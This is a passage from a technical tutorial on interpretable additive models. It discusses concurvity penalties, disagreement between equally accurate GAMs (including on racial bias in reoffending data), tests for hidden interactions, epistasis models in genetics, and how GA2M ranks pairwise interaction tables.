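Siems and colleagues examined the Californian housing data more closely, training 60 models with the penalty and 60 without. The penalty cut concurvity from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the root mean squared test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. They consider this increase modest. In squared terms, however, the error rises by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.41, a larger difference than Di Cecco found between boosting, backfitting and joint training on the same data.

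The penalty mainly changed the tables for correlated inputs. Without it, the contributions of population and number of households were large and mostly cancelled each other out, as in the bottom row of the thermometer example. With it, both tables were nearly flat. The table for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other inputs, hardly changed.

The penalty made each model simpler to read, and importance rankings also varied less between random starts. But for some correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the penalized models fell into two groups, and an input that was important in one group was unimportant in the other.

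A strong penalty can also remove a real effect. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs agree in 80% of cases, and each truly adds 1 to the outcome. Their contributions then have a correlation of 0.6, whatever the size of the gaps in their tables. Only flattening one table reduces this correlation, and the other table then shows a gap of 1.6. Penalizing concurvity therefore favors a certain kind of table, which may not match the true effects.

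Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) raise a related objection in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. They trained penalized models on two strongly correlated inputs that also interact. As the penalty grew, the two learned functions became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so the two inputs' contributions remained difficult to separate.

They also show how easily one input can replace another. In an artificial dataset with seven inputs, the outcome depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 is almost exactly the square of input 3. A model given inputs 1, 5 and 6 had a test error of 0.528, and one given inputs 1, 3 and 6 had an error of 0.539. This difference is about as large as the variation between random starts, which was about 0.01, so a developer could easily choose the wrong set.

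Siems and colleagues had tried their penalty on the same artificial design. Without it, input 5 ranked only fifth in importance. Adding the penalty put the three correct inputs in the top three places and reduced the share of variance explained from 80.8% to 79.3%. An ordinary penalty on the size of the contributions also ranked those three inputs highest, although it left concurvity almost unchanged, so lower concurvity wasn't necessary for finding the right inputs here.

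### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared nine ways of training additive models on ten datasets from medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail. Four of the methods were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%:

- the EBM;
- boosted one-split trees from the program XGBoost;
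- smooth splines;
- FLAM, which penalizes jumps between neighbouring values and so produces long flat stretches.

Their tables often differed, most clearly on a dataset of 6,172 Florida defendants that researchers use to study racial bias in COMPAS and other predictions of reoffending. Splines and FLAM both showed a strong effect of race. A variant of the EBM that always picks the most useful input next showed almost none, yet its AUC of 74.5% was slightly higher than the 74.3% for splines and 74.2% for FLAM. Splines and FLAM also differed on length of stay, which strongly raised the predicted risk in one model and had no effect in the other.

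Someone looking for racial bias could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the software. A flat table for race doesn't show that a model treats groups alike, because correlated inputs can carry the same information. Greedy training makes a misleadingly flat table more likely, because little of the shared effect is left for race once a stronger input has absorbed most of it. The ordinary EBM, which trains on each input in turn, did show an effect of race. Chang and colleagues recommend such models for finding bias, but note that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causes.

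The choice of method also affected how accurate predictions were for small groups. Compared with the ordinary EBM, the greedy variant's prediction loss was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. Removing race from the ordinary EBM had a similar effect, raising loss by 0.1% overall and 6.1% for Asian defendants. These figures are uncertain because the dataset has only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy variant did better for the 11 Native Americans. In the census data, which give somewhat firmer evidence, the greedy variant's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

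Correlated inputs explain only part of the disagreement, since each method is also biased towards certain shapes. To separate these two causes, Chang and colleagues kept the inputs from real records but generated the outcomes from known additive models. Each method recovered the true functions best when a model of its own type had generated the outcomes. High accuracy was a less reliable sign of correct functions with splines than with any other method, especially when the true functions had jumps.

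### Newer evidence on stability

Researchers call it the Rashomon effect when many models predict about equally well but differ inside. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that these differences can extend to a model's whole layout. Some GAMs perform well with a few inputs and complicated shapes, and others do so with more inputs and simpler shapes.

Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, measured how much tables change with the training data. They trained each kind of model on ten random samples from each of nine datasets, then divided the squared differences between the ten versions of a table by the squared size of its contributions. A score of 0 means all ten versions are identical. On Californian house prices, neural additive models scored 0.045, while their new design, which builds each function from centred S-shaped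 curves, scored 0.012. The new design was more stable on all nine datasets and about as accurate.

Results from two other designs support the same conclusion. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports functions that are more stable than those of a neural additive model, and *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) reports an improvement on the design of Park and colleagues.

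These gains don't solve concurvity. When each function has one input, the condition Park and colleagues use to make functions unique amounts to centring. It removes arbitrary constants, but all three rows of the thermometer example would satisfy it. A method can also give stable results because it always makes the same arbitrary choice.

Park and colleagues found a misleading table in their own work. They predicted whether a face in a photograph was male from attributes such as "no beard" and "wearing lipstick". In one trained model, both attributes raised the score for "male", when they would be expected to lower it. Forcing both functions to fall gave similar accuracy. The predictions alone would not have revealed the problem.

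### Response, association and cause

A reader may draw three kinds of conclusion from a table, and each needs different evidence. In a model of deaths in intensive care, Chang and colleagues found that the EBM's table for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. They suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. For the dip at 175, the possible conclusions are:

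| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model response | The model gives a lower score just above 175 than just below, if the other inputs stay the same | The table |
| Association | Patients just above 175 died less often than patients just below | Outcomes of the two groups |
| Cause | Raising a patient's blood pressure past 175 would lower the risk of death | An experiment, or strong assumptions about what else affects the outcome |

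The table shows only how the model responds. It shows this correctly even under concurvity, because each of the competing models responds as its own tables show.

Even the association is uncertain, because the dips could partly come from the training method. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, boosted trees still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Comparing the death rates on either side of 175 would help check this. Acting on the causal claim would be dangerous. If the treatment explanation is right, patients above the threshold did better because of their care, as with asthma in the pneumonia model.

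An input that the model lacks can also distort a table. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that, if the true relationship is additive and the model predicts a number, leaving out input z changes the fitted function for x as follows:

fitted effect of x = true effect of x + average effect of z among examples with that x

This is why B's table in the earlier backfitting example shows a gap of 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 when the model leaves out A. Retraining on more data would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct it.

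Pfeuffer and colleagues also examined methods that force a model's predictions to be uncorrelated with the missing input. They prove that this doesn't generally remove the error. They instead include the input in the model and estimate its effect separately, which is possible only if the input was recorded.

Adding inputs doesn't always bring a table closer to the causal effect a reader wants. Suppose exercise shortens hospital stays by 0.3 days directly and also reduces the share of people with high blood pressure from 60% to 20%. If high blood pressure adds one day to a stay, exercise shortens stays by another 0.4 days on average by reducing it, for a total of 0.7. A model that includes blood pressure shows only the direct effect of 0.3 in the table for exercise, but someone deciding whether to recommend exercise needs the total effect.

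### Checking whether a table is stable

A first check is to retrain the model with different random seeds, and separately on resampled data. Changing the seed shows how much the tables depend on starting values and random choices, while resampling shows how much they depend on individual examples. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that starting weights tended to cause the largest differences in explanations. That study used attribution maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, so the result may not carry over to tables. In the thermometer example, a table neuron that always starts at zero would learn the same tables with every seed, even though those tables are arbitrary.

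It helps to plot every version of a table as a thin line, not only the average. If the effect appears in the latitude table in half the models and in the longitude table in the other half, the average shows a moderate effect of each, which no single model has. For a correlated pair, it also helps to plot the sum of the two contributions. If the sum is stable while the separate tables vary, the data support a statement about the pair but not about either input alone.

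The spread between retrained models is not a confidence interval. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* tested intervals from 250 resampled EBMs on artificial data with 1,000 examples. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only 29% of the time with five inputs and 51% with 20. The paper's method reached about 95%, but its intervals were five to seven times as wide and its prediction errors were larger. The theory behind the method also assumes that the inputs are sufficiently distinct, so it offers no guarantee under strong concurvity.

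Comparing training methods can expose choices that retraining with the same method repeats. A useful set would include cyclic boosting, greedy boosting and splines, since they favour different shapes and divide shared effects differently. Agreement between the methods is encouraging but not conclusive. In the Californian data, average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco attributes the methods' agreement on such inputs partly to a shared preference for smooth functions.

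Another test is to drop one of the correlated inputs and retrain. If accuracy hardly changes whichever input is dropped, the data don't determine which one matters. The developer can then keep the input that is easier to measure or explain, or merge the two, for example by averaging the readings of two thermometers. The remaining table describes their shared effect and should be labeled as such. Dropping an input can still harm a small group for whom it matters, as in the census data, so the developer should check accuracy for each group as well as overall.

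When several sets of tables remain plausible, Zhang and colleagues favour giving experts all of them instead of a single model. After deployment, if a new record doesn't follow the earlier correlation between two inputs, a program can also calculate the score with each set of tables and flag the record if the scores differ widely.

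## Testing for interactions that the tables hide

A table can stay the same across random seeds, samples and training methods and still mislead, because a table neuron has nowhere to store an interaction. Suppose a treatment adds 1 to an outcome in group A, subtracts 1 in an equally large group B, and does nothing when doctors withhold it. Half of each group receives the treatment. The best additive fit gives these predictions:

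| Patients | Actual outcome | Additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, treated | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Group A, untreated | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group B, treated | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group B, untreated | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The group table contains +0.5 and −0.5. The treatment table contains two zeros, because treated and untreated patients both have an average outcome of 0. The zeros correctly show that the neuron ignores treatment, but in the data treatment affects every patient's outcome, and more data would not change the zeros.

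If the groups are unequal, for example with 80% of patients in group A, the treatment table shows a gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is too small for group A and has the wrong sign for group B.

### Checking the scale first

Some interactions appear only because of the scale on which the analyst measures the output. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs each add 1 to a score of −2:

| First input | Second input | Score | Probability |
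|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −2 | 0.12 |
| yes | no | −1 | 0.27 |
| no | yes | −1 | 0.27 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.50 |

The first input raises the probability by 0.15 when the second is "no" and by 0.23 when it is "yes". The inputs therefore interact in their effect on the probability but not on the score, which two tables reproduce exactly.

Medical researchers face the same choice of scale in factorial trials, which test two treatments at once by giving patients either, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, set out three definitions of an interaction. In these formulas, p₁₁ is the event rate with both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither. The last column applies the definitions to the four probabilities above:

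| Scale | Measure of interaction | No interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ | 0 | +0.08 |
| Ratios | p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁) | 1 | 0.82 |
| Odds ratios | the same ratio, with odds in place of probabilities | 1 | 1 |

The same four numbers can therefore show a positive interaction, a negative one or none, depending on the scale used. For a yes-or-no question, an analyst checking whether a table neuron is adequate should test for interactions in the score, because the neuron adds its table values to get the score.

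A change of scale can't remove every interaction. An increasing output function preserves order, so if a treatment raises the score in one group and lowers it in another, it also raises the output in the first group and lowers it in the second. No increasing function could therefore make the treatment example additive.

### Genetics: many tables followed by one curve

Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis. A "global epistasis" model adds up the effects of mutations on a hidden scale, then converts the sum into the measured quantity with a single curve. It is a table neuron with one table per position in the sequence, except that the output function is also learned. In many experiments, much of the epistasis disappears once the model includes a suitable curve.

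*MAVE-NN* (Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues, 2022) presents software for fitting such models. One of its datasets covers GB1, a small protein domain that binds to antibodies. It includes all 1,045 single mutations at 55 positions and nearly all possible double mutations (530,737). The fitted tables show which positions touch the antibody and that the amino acid proline tends to weaken binding wherever it appears. Together, the tables and the S-shaped curve captured 69–81% of the information that the sequences carry about the measurements.

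Single mutations alone can't reveal the curve. A mutation with little measured effect might have a small table entry, or a large one that falls on a flat part of the curve. Double mutations separate these cases because they show the same mutation's effect from a different starting score. Tareen and colleagues recovered the curve for GB1 from all the single mutations and only about 500 double mutations.

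Their second test shows what a curve can't fix. The data measure how efficiently cells process RNA (splicing) for nearly all of 32,768 short sequences. Tareen and colleagues compared models by how many bits of information their scores carried about new measurements:

| Model | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Tables fitted first, curve afterwards | 0.180 |
| Tables and curve fitted together | 0.257 |
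| The same, with a pair table for every two positions | 0.374 |
| Unrestricted network and curve | 0.458 |

Repeat experiments suggest that at least 0.462 bits were available. Fitting the curve at the same time helped, although the first model came from another program with less flexible curves. The remaining gap shows that the hidden scale itself contains interactions, some among more than two positions.

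Birgy, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis*, found a physical reason for the curve. They measured how well bacteria carrying different variants of a resistance enzyme grew in an antibiotic. They tested more than 14,000 variants, each with one or two mutations in the same 11 positions. In their model, every mutation adds a fixed amount to the enzyme's folding energy, and the logistic function converts the total into the share of copies that fold correctly.

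The original enzyme has an estimated folding energy of −4.5 kcal/mol, so nearly all copies fold. At 37 °C, a mutation that adds 3 kcal/mol would leave about 92% folded. Two such mutations would leave 8%. Multiplying their separate effects would predict about 85%. The mutations' energies add without interacting, but the second mutation moves the total across the steep part of the curve that relates folding energy to the fraction folded.

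Birgy and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between this model's predicted interactions and the measured ones. The model fitted worse for positions less than 6 ångströms apart, where the mutated parts can touch. One mutation was slightly harmful alone but helpful alongside certain changes at the neighbouring position, partly because the electrical charges balanced out. The curve in the model does not explain these interactions between neighbours.

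A new scale doesn't always make a dataset simpler. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* describes binding data for which the best model needed interactions almost as complex after a logistic transformation as before it. *MoCHI* presents a program that estimates the curve and the specific interactions together, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which explains the data.

### Comparing an additive model with an unrestricted one

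Once the scale is settled, an analyst still can't test for interactions by examining the table neuron, because its score is additive whatever the data contain. The analyst needs a second model that can represent interactions. The simplest test compares their errors:

1. Train an additive model and an unrestricted model of the same general kind on the same data.
2. Measure both errors on examples that neither model has seen.
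3. Repeat with other random seeds and other splits of the data, to see whether the gap exceeds the chance variation.
4. Compare the errors within groups of examples as well as overall, because a large interaction may affect only a few people.

In the treatment example, the additive model has a mean squared error of 0.25 and an unrestricted model can reach 0.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, compared an additive model with an unrestricted one on 5,000 artificial examples with 100 inputs, of which eight affected the outcome. Three of the eight interacted jointly, two interacted as a pair, and three had additive effects. The additive model's error was 0.61 times the error from always guessing the median, and the unrestricted model's was 0.49 times. Much of that error came from random noise that no model could predict. Measured against the true function,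 the errors were 0.43 and 0.18. A modest gap on noisy data can therefore hide a large difference in how well the models fit the true function.

The analyst can test a single interaction by forbidding only that one in the second model. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes an earlier method, Additive Groves, that does this with regression trees. Additive Groves works for interactions of any shape, but each candidate requires a separate test, so checking every pair among 100 inputs takes 4,950 tests.

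Finding no accuracy gap between the additive and unrestricted models is only weak evidence that there is no interaction. The unrestricted model may have had too few examples to learn the interaction, or overfitting elsewhere may have cancelled the accuracy it gained from learning it. The same caution applies to the collider study, where a deeper network hardly improved on the additive one at two of the three stages.

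### Plotting one curve for each record

An average response curve can hide an interaction in an unrestricted model, just as a table does. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) trained boosted trees on 1,000 artificial examples. One input had a slope of +5 for about half the examples and −5 for the others, depending on the value of another input. The average response curve for that input was almost flat.

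Goldstein and colleagues instead draw a separate curve for each record. They vary one input across its range, keep the record's other inputs fixed and plot the model's output. If the input does not interact with the others, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. In the artificial example, one set of curves rose and the other fell.

They also applied the method to a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for the age of the houses was largely flat. Colouring the individual curves by house size showed that predicted prices rose with age in neighbourhoods where houses had many rooms and fell where houses had few. The differences reached about 14% of the price range. Such plots show the form of an interaction, which a single number can't, but somebody has to inspect one for each input.

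### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic condenses the same idea into a number for each pair of inputs, j and k:

1. Put one value of input j into every record, leave the other inputs alone and average the model's scores. Doing this for each value gives the partial dependence F_j.
2. Calculate F_k in the same way, and F_jk by setting both inputs together.
3. Centre all three, so that each averages zero over the data.
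4. Measure how much of F_jk the other two fail to explain:

H² = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²

The sums run over the records. In the treatment example, F_jk takes the values +1, 0, −1 and 0, the treatment's own curve is 0 throughout, and the group's curve is +0.5 or −0.5. The unexplained parts are all +0.5 or −0.5, so H² = (4 × 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. An additive model has an H² of 0, and a model of exclusive-or with balanced inputs has an H² of 1.

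Testing every pair is slow, so Friedman and Popescu first test each input for interactions with all the others combined. They then test pairs that include the inputs that scored high, and finally groups of three. In their artificial data, they found the three-way interaction and the separate pair, with no evidence of any others. In the Boston house price data, the number of rooms interacted with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio in schools.

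Even when the data contain no interactions, a flexible model learns a few by chance. Friedman and Popescu estimate how high H would then be:

1. Fit an additive model and record its errors.
2. Shuffle the errors among the examples and add them to the additive predictions, which creates artificial outcomes without interactions.
3. Train the unrestricted model on these outcomes and calculate H.
4. Repeat, and check whether the original H lies clearly above these values.

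The test used ten repetitions, which is enough for a rough comparison but not for a precise significance level. For random forests, *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (2014) provides formal tests based on predictions over a grid of input values.

Without such a comparison, H is hard to interpret. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that no accepted threshold separates weak from strong interactions, that H can exceed 1, and that estimates from a random subsample can be unstable. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) adds that H can be high when neither input matters, because it is then a ratio of two tiny numbers. This happened in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), where two pairs of irrelevant inputs had higher H values than the pair that interacted. Dividing by the variation in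 the model's whole score, as Friedman and Popescu suggest for finding influential interactions, makes such pairs stand out less.

Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. If two thermometers always give the same reading, the square of the first reading equals the product of the two. A flexible model might learn the product, which is an interaction, even though a single U-shaped table would fit the data equally well. The H-statistic correctly detects an interaction in that model, but the data don't require one. The statistic's averages also rely on combinations that may never occur, such as one thermometer reading high and the other low.

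### A difference between four predictions

Di Cecco measures interactions without calculating averages first. The test takes two records, x and a partner, swaps their values of input i and combines four predictions:

Q = f(x) − f(x with the partner's value of i) − f(the partner with x's value of i) + f(the partner)

In the treatment example, let x be a treated patient in group A and the partner an untreated patient in group B. Swapping the treatment gives an untreated patient in group A and a treated patient in group B:

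Q = 1 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 2

The four predictions are the corners of a square, and Q is the difference between the sums of opposite corners. If two records have the same treatment or the same group, Q is 0. This is true of three quarters of random pairs. Q² is 4 for the remaining quarter, so its average is 4 / 4 = 1.

For a treated patient in group A, the signed average of Q over all possible partners is 2 / 4 = 0.5, exactly the part of the outcome that the additive fit missed. Di Cecco shows that this average always equals the sum of the interaction terms that involve input i, in the decomposition that underlies interventional Shapley values.

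If a function is additive, Q is always 0, because the terms cancel as in the earlier proof about opposite corners. Di Cecco also proves the converse, that a function is additive if Q is 0 for every input and every pair of points. With three inputs, the proof runs as follows:

1. Choose a fixed reference point, c = (c₁, c₂, c₃), as the partner. For the first input, Q = 0 then means that f(x₁, x₂, x₃) − f(c₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₁, c₂, c₃) − f(c₁, c₂, c₃).
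2. The right-hand side depends only on x₁. Call it g₁(x₁). Replacing x₁ with c₁ therefore changes the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs are.
3. Define g₂(x₂) and g₃(x₃) in the same way, and replace the three inputs with their reference values one after another.
4. Adding the three changes gives f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(c) + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃), which is additive.

The proof also constructs the tables, with f(c) as the bias. It requires that every combination of input values is allowed.

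Derivatives, a more familiar test for interactions, fail for a common type of network. The hidden unit max(0, x + z − 1) from the first section consists of two flat surfaces joined at a crease. The slope in x changes with z only at the crease, so a test of slopes at random points misses the interaction. Q detects it, since with corners at x = 0 and 1 and z = 0 and 1, Q = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

### Removing interactions from a network

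Di Cecco turns the test into a training penalty called the quadrilateral loss. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times the average of Q², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step pairs the records in a batch at random and tests four randomly chosen inputs. For yes-or-no questions, the penalty applies to the score, so it excludes the interactions that the logistic function creates in the probability.

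The main experiment used 20,433 Californian districts, eight inputs and networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. The errors are mean squared errors for house prices in units of $100,000, averaged over three random seeds:

| Penalty strength λ | Average Q² | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.470 |

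The weakest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction for 0.008 more error, but removing nearly all of it raised the error by 0.100. Di Cecco concludes that the unpenalized network had many unnecessary interactions, and that training could easily have found an almost additive function with nearly the same accuracy. The 91% refers to squared values, which give extreme cases great weight. The typical size of Q, measured by its root mean square, fell by 71%, from 0.92 to 0.27.

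The penalty also affected how far readers could trust the response curves. Di Cecco varied one input at a time while holding the others at their averages. The curves for median income and house age looked almost the same at every penalty strength, but those for latitude and longitude kept changing shape until the strength, λ, reached about 10. At weaker penalties, the latitude and longitude curves still depended on the values chosen for the other inputs.

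A network penalized for interactions is only nearly additive. To make it exactly additive, Di Cecco assigned each hidden unit to one input, zeroed its connections to the other inputs, and trained the network further. For networks with two hidden layers, this gave an error of 0.395, close to the 0.388 of a neural additive model trained from scratch. Gradually shrinking the unwanted weights during training, without first penalizing interactions, gave an error of 0.439 in a single run.

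Di Cecco's most accurate exactly additive network instead computes one curve per input from a single shared network, holding the other inputs at their averages, and adds the curves. Training all the curves together gave an error of 0.376. An ordinary network with two hidden layers reached 0.282, so requiring additivity still raised the error substantially on these data.

### Which interactions survive

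By measuring Q for each input throughout training, Di Cecco could see which interactions gave way to the penalty. The resulting plots are called surrender curves. In one run on the Californian data, average Q² changed as follows between the end of a warm-up without the penalty and the end of training:

| Input | After warm-up | At the end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.899 | 0.0007 | 1,342-fold |
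| Longitude | 0.870 | 0.0006 | 1,518-fold |
| Average rooms | 0.592 | 0.0009 | 667-fold |
| Median income | 0.090 | 0.0008 | 113-fold |
| Average occupancy | 0.011 | 0.0019 | 6-fold |

The interactions of latitude and longitude nearly vanished, although Di Cecco had expected them to last longest. Occupancy went from the smallest value of the eight inputs to the largest.

An interaction's initial size weakly predicts its final size on average. It seemed to have no predictive value in this run, but Di Cecco then repeated the experiment with five seeds on each of four datasets. The rank correlation between initial and final size averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. A ranking from a single run is therefore unreliable, which matters to developers who train a flexible network, rank its interactions and keep only the largest.

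The interactions that survive the penalty aren't necessarily the most valuable ones. Di Cecco attributes most of the accuracy that additive models lose on these data to the joint effect of latitude and longitude, yet the penalized network lost almost all its interactions for both. The curves show which interactions a network keeps under the penalty, and these can differ from the interactions in the data. The curves also give a total for each input without showing which other inputs it interacts with. Di Cecco proposes a version of the test that uses eight predictions to check pairs of inputs, but doesn't try it.

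### Results on other datasets

Di Cecco compared the models on five more datasets, using networks with two hidden layers and λ = 1. The table gives test errors, which are comparable only within a row, and the share of the ordinary network's average Q² that remained after the penalty:

| Dataset | Examples | Ordinary network | Penalized network | Interaction left | Best exactly additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
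| Californian houses | 20,433 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 1.6% | 0.338 |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 2.7% | 4.41 |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 26% | 0.412 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 64.2 | 70.4 | 21% | 32.3 |
| Bicycle rentals | 728 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 17% | 0.399 |
| Boston houses | 506 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 22% | 12.13 |

On three of the six datasets, the best additive model had a lower error than the ordinary network. The difference on abalone is well within the variation between seeds. In a separate test on the wine data, every penalty strength from 0.3 to 3 improved accuracy with all ten seeds. The interactions that the penalty removed there were mostly overfitting.

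The concrete data show why both models in a comparison should be of the same kind. The additive model that halved the error consisted of boosted one-split trees, which suit the sharp thresholds in these data. Additive neural networks had errors from 48.0 to 80.1, depending on how Di Cecco built and trained them. The best of them improved on the ordinary network by only about half as much as the trees did. The other half of the trees' advantage comes from the kind of model rather than from additivity. A first test with three seeds suggested that the penalty helped here too, but with ten seeds only the weakest penalty showed a benefit, which was small and uncertain.

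Three small medical datasets, with 303 to 768 patients, favoured additive models more consistently. For heart disease, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.895, and the additive models ranged from 0.905 to 0.926. For diabetes in a second dataset, the ordinary network had 0.812 and the additive models 0.837 to 0.845. The only exception was in the third dataset, on the progression of diabetes, where boosted trees did slightly worse than the ordinary network. With so few patients, these results show only that the networks couldn't learn interactions reliably, and the diseases may still involve them.

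Choosing λ for accuracy alone defeats its purpose. When Di Cecco did this with an automatic search on the Californian data, the selected λ of about 0.06 lowered the error to 0.301 by largely giving up additivity. Di Cecco recommends first deciding how much interaction is acceptable. A starting point is the λ at which the penalty equals the ordinary network's prediction error, which ranged from 0.18 for the Californian data to 6.6 for the diabetes-progression data.

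### Failures and limits

Three of Di Cecco's methods failed without an error message:

- **Deleted connections came back.** The training program, Adam, keeps running averages of past updates. After Di Cecco set the unwanted weights to zero, these averages moved them away from zero again. The measured departure from additivity rose from about 0.000001 to 0.03 while accuracy looked normal. Resetting the weights after every step fixed this.
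- **One input took all the hidden units.** Di Cecco's program assigned each unit to the input with the strongest connection. Without limits, a single input won every unit, and the model lost median income, latitude and longitude. Minimum and maximum quotas for each input solved the problem.
- **Backfitting on a shared network diverged.** As described earlier, refitting one curve changed the others. Training all the curves together avoided this.

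The first failure is a reason to test the finished model as well as the training design, since Q would have revealed it immediately.

The evidence comes from small networks, mostly with two hidden layers of 64 units, and from datasets with at most 13 inputs. The penalty roughly tripled the training time, and Di Cecco didn't test how training time grows with more inputs. Random sampling also limits the penalty's precision. Average Q² stopped falling at about 0.0001, so the penalty alone can't guarantee exact additivity.

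The penalty also uses only pairs of training records, so interactions can survive in regions that those records and their swaps don't reach. Swaps can also produce impossible inputs. For example, a San Francisco district with the latitude of Los Angeles would lie in the Pacific Ocean, and a large Q there may reflect how the network extrapolates rather than how house prices behave. A network that passes the test on one population may fail on another with different combinations of inputs, so developers should repeat it on records from the new population.

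## Adding tables for pairs of inputs

If a test shows that two inputs interact, the standard fix is to keep the per-input tables and add a pair table for those two inputs. A pair table has a row for each bin of one input and a column for each bin of the other. The neuron looks up one entry and adds it to the score.

In the treatment example from the previous section, the pair table can hold the errors that the additive fit left over:

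| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group B | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A treated patient in group A now scores 0.5 from the group table, 0 from the treatment table and 0.5 from the pair table, which gives the correct outcome of 1. The effect of treatment in group A is the step in the treatment table (0) plus the step along the top row of the pair table (+1). In group B, the same calculation gives −1.

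Larger pair tables are easier to read as heat maps, which show each entry as a colour. If every row changes by the same amounts from column to column, the inputs don't interact, and two per-input tables could replace the pair table.

### Too many candidates

With d inputs there are d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs, and a pair table with K bins per input has K² entries. With 32 bins, the numbers grow as follows:

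| Inputs | Possible pairs | Entries in all per-input tables | Entries in all pair tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 320 | 46,080 |
| 30 | 435 | 960 | 445,440 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3,200 | 5,068,800 |

If 10,000 examples are spread evenly over the bins, each per-input entry is learned from about 310 examples and each pair entry from about ten. *LIT-LVM* (2025) warns that there are often more possible pairs than examples, so a model that includes every pair can overfit even with penalties on the size of the pair terms.

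One shortcut is to consider only pairs in which each input matters on its own. This would miss the pair in the treatment example, because the treatment table is flat.

### How GA2M ranks the pairs

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, gave the standard procedure, which EBMs also use. They call the resulting models GA2Ms, short for generalized additive models plus interactions. Ideally, a program would add the most useful pair, retrain the whole model, and repeat until accuracy stopped improving. That takes too long with many inputs, so the practical version has two stages:

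1. Train the per-input tables by boosting until they stop improving, then freeze them.
2. Rank all pairs by how well a very simple model of each pair predicts the residuals that the per-input tables leave, and train pair tables for the highest-ranked pairs.

The ranking method, FAST, cuts the range of each input in a pair once, dividing the examples into four quadrants. It uses the average residual in each quadrant as the prediction there and adds up the squared errors. It tries every combination of cuts and ranks pairs by their lowest total, smallest first.

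Suppose the treatment example has 100 patients, 25 for each combination of group and treatment. The residuals are all +0.5 or −0.5, so their squares add up to 25. Cutting by group and treatment gives quadrants with averages of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and subtracting these averages from the residuals reduces the total to 0. Cutting by treatment and an unrelated input, such as eye colour, gives four averages of about 0 and leaves the total at about 25.

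FAST first sorts the examples into a grid of b × b bins and keeps running totals. It can then calculate the totals for any quadrant by adding and subtracting, without going back to the data for each cut. The work for one pair therefore grows with the number of examples plus b². To rank pairs, Lou and colleagues used eight bins per input, which worked best in their tests. They used up to 256 for the final tables.

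In a test on 10,000 artificial examples with ten inputs and 11 interacting pairs, FAST put ten of the true pairs at the top and ranked the last one, a weak interaction, below a false pair. Additive Groves, the slower method from the previous section, found all 11 but took almost a week. FAST ranked the pairs in under a second, after about ten seconds spent mostly on training the additive model. But with 100 inputs, it needed at least a million examples to rank the pairs fairly well.

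A single cut per input also misses some patterns. If the residuals alternate between +1 and −1 on a 4 × 4 checkerboard, the best pair of cuts removes only a ninth of the squared error, although a pair table could remove all of it.

Correlated inputs can produce false pairs, because an input that closely tracks one member of a true pair also seems to interact with the other. When Lou and colleagues gave two inputs a correlation of 0.95, FAST selected one of these false pairs, but its table shrank during the second stage as the true pair's table took over the effect. Developers should therefore rank the finished pair tables again by the size of their contributions.

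### Effects can move between tables

Pair tables create a new ambiguity, because adding a number to every entry in one row of a pair table and subtracting it from the matching entry in the per-input table doesn't change any score. Unlike concurvity, this ambiguity exists even with independent inputs and unlimited data.

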